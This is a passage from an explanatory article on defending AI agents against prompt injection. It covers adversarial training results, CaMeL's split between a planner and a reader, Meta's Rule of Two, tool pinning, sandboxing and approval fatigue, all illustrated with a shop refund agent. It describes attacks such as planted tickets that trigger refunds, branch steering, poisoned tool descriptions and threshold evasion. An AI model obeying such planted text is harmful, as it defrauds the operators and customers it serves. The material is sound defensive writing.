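Only the first row has a large gap, and the others differ by one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, the two collections were almost the same size. "Easier to hijack" means easier than the model trained on the other collection, not than an untrained one. According to Zorz, the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the original Qwen3-4B, so training on either collection helped that model. The experiment shows that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence, but not that adding attacks to a given collection makes a model worse.

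He and colleagues think PISmith kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. They built a program that sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for finding a new technique. After the models were trained on this attacker's attacks with an improved training method, attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks, even when attackers made about 250 attempts at each. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original. The older methods had made Llama-8B worse at ordinary tasks. It completed 39 of 97 before training, but only 15 after training with the copying method on RL-Hammer's attacks.

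Defenders reply that no single defence has to last forever. Gavish, of Google's security team, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variants of them, and retrains its filters and models. It can change a central configuration to block a newly discovered attack before the retraining is finished. Google says this has reduced successful attacks on Gemini, but Gavish's post gives no figures.

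Ruan and colleagues automated part of this cycle. Their program analyses failed defences and rewrites the software around the agent without changing the model. In their tests with fixed attacks, the resulting success rates varied by attacker position.

| What the attacker controlled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The user's request | 15.4% |
| An installed skill | 10.2% |
| Stored memory | 6.7% |
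| Outside content | 1.0% |

Hand-written defences let through between 13% and 66% of attacks in the same tests. The remaining attacks succeeded most often when the attacker was the user, perhaps because an agent has to act on the user's request. Providers also cite results from their own tests with adaptive attackers, including the low injection rates in Anthropic's recent system cards and OpenAI's 0.2% for protected reasoning. Tests by an outside team with the same access would be more convincing.

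### Limiting what a misled model can do

An operator can instead assume that some planted text will mislead the model, then limit the damage it can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by 11 researchers that takes this approach. Its designs give up some usefulness for security by preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

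Willison's three dangerous conditions are access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing one of them prevents data theft but not every other harm. If the shop's assistant could read tickets and customer records but not send anything outside the shop, a planted ticket could still make it pay an undeserved refund.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison discussed in November 2025 in his series of posts *Prompt injection*, covers that case. The rule allows an agent to have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not work without human supervision. The rule differs from Willison's list mainly by treating the ability to change something the same as the ability to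 send data out. The shop's assistant has all three properties because it can pay refunds, so under Meta's rule a person should approve refunds or the shop should remove one of the properties.

An agent that follows the rule can still do harm. An agent that reads customers' comments and edits the public help pages has only two of the properties, unless the shop counts the help pages as a sensitive system. A planted comment could make it add the fraudster's redelivery link to a page that every customer reads. Neither list is meant for jailbreaks, which need no private data and can do harm through text alone.

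### CaMeL and the refund tool

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant that uses two models. The privileged model plans the work and has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads documents but has no tools. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, develops this idea.

Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund because a kettle has not arrived. The planner sees the customer's message, the shop's instructions and the descriptions of the tools. Before it has seen any order, ticket or tracking result, it writes a short program:

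```
order    = find_order(customer)
status   = track_parcel(order.parcel_number)
refunded = ask_reader("Has this order been refunded? yes/no", tickets)
if status == "lost" and refunded == "no":
    refund(order.amount, order.card)
```

Software called an interpreter then runs the program line by line. It stores the order and the tracking result as values that the planner never reads. On the third line, the quarantined model reads the tickets and may return only "yes" or "no". If a ticket contains an instruction to send $500 to another card, the quarantined model has no tool to carry it out and no way to pass it to the planner.

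The interpreter also records where each value came from. Before issuing the refund, it checks that the amount and card number came from the shop's order records. If a less carefully written program had taken the card number from a ticket, the refund would fail this check. TechSpot reports that CaMeL can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it. The shop would have to send the confirmation request to its staff, because a dishonest customer would approve it.

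A planted ticket can still affect the answer on the third line. If it leads the quarantined model to answer that nobody has refunded the order, the customer may be paid twice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker can influence which planned steps run but cannot add a new one.

CaMeL also protects less against some positions than others. It treats the user's request as trusted, so if a customer pastes in a fraudster's email, the planner reads that text as part of the request. It also trusts tool descriptions, so the tracking company can put a command into the plan through its tool's description, though not through a tracking result. If the company falsely reports a parcel as lost, the program will pay the refund as planned.

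Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent divides the work among several others. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models and used CaMeL without any rules on data, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

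All the attacks that still worked exploited the boundary between agents. One agent put text from a web page into its request to a second agent, whose planner treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The researchers then sent instructions and untrusted values separately, and no attack in the test succeeded.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, or about 24 of the 112 tasks. For the two strongest models, the reduction was 13.4 points. The separate channel for untrusted values lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. A planner that writes its program in advance cannot change that program when a tool returns an unexpected result. It also needs the format of every result, so the researchers had to add those formats to the tool descriptions.

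For refunds, the shop could write the five-line program itself and use the model only to understand the customer and phrase the reply. This would give much of the same protection without relying on a planner, but only for tasks the shop can specify in advance.

### Defences against a tool's controller

Reviewing a tool means reading its description as well as its code, as Invariant Labs' adding tool showed. The shop can also replace the supplier's description of the tracking tool with its own, which completely closes one of the supplier's channels to the model.

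Version pinning stops the supplier from changing a tool unnoticed after the shop has reviewed it. During the review, the shop computes a hash of the tool's description and code. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. The shop's software then refuses to load the tool if the hash is different. Pinning would stop what Invariant Labs calls a rug pull, a change made after approval, but it also keeps out security fixes until someone reviews the new version. If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the shop can pin the description but not the code that produces the results.

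Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. The tracking tool needs only a parcel number, so the shop's software can reject any call to it that contains anything else. This would block a call containing the whole conversation, even if the model was following the tool's description when it made the call. The shop can also keep the tracking tool and the refund tool in separate agents, so that the tracking tool's description cannot influence how the model uses the refund tool. Gavish lists tool-chaining policies among Google's defences. The shop could use one to forbid its staff's assistant from sending email after reading a message from outside.

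Sandboxing runs a tool's code without access to the shop's files, passwords or other programs. It works against most of the malicious programs in the MalTool study, because they needed the agent's access to the computer. A tracking tool that has to contact its maker's server can still send that server whatever the model gives the tool, so a sandbox works best together with strict limits on what the tool receives. Sandboxing doesn't protect against a misleading tool description, because the model reads the description outside the sandbox.

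The last check is to ask the user before an action takes place. The dialog has to show the whole action. Cursor's dialog cut a field short, so users could not see the stolen key in it. The dialog's information should also come from the software that will carry out the action, because a summary written by a misled model may be wrong.

Frequent approval requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people click "yes" without reading. Suppose a shop's agent asks an employee for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 4,000 is harmful. The employee will see a harmful request about once every 100 working days, and is unlikely to read it closely after approving so many harmless ones. If the agent asks only about payments over $100 and new recipients, it might ask twice a day. A harmful request that meets those conditions would then be one in 200 rather than one in 4,000. An attacker who learns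 the $100 threshold can ask for $90 instead, so the shop would also need a daily limit on the agent's total payments.
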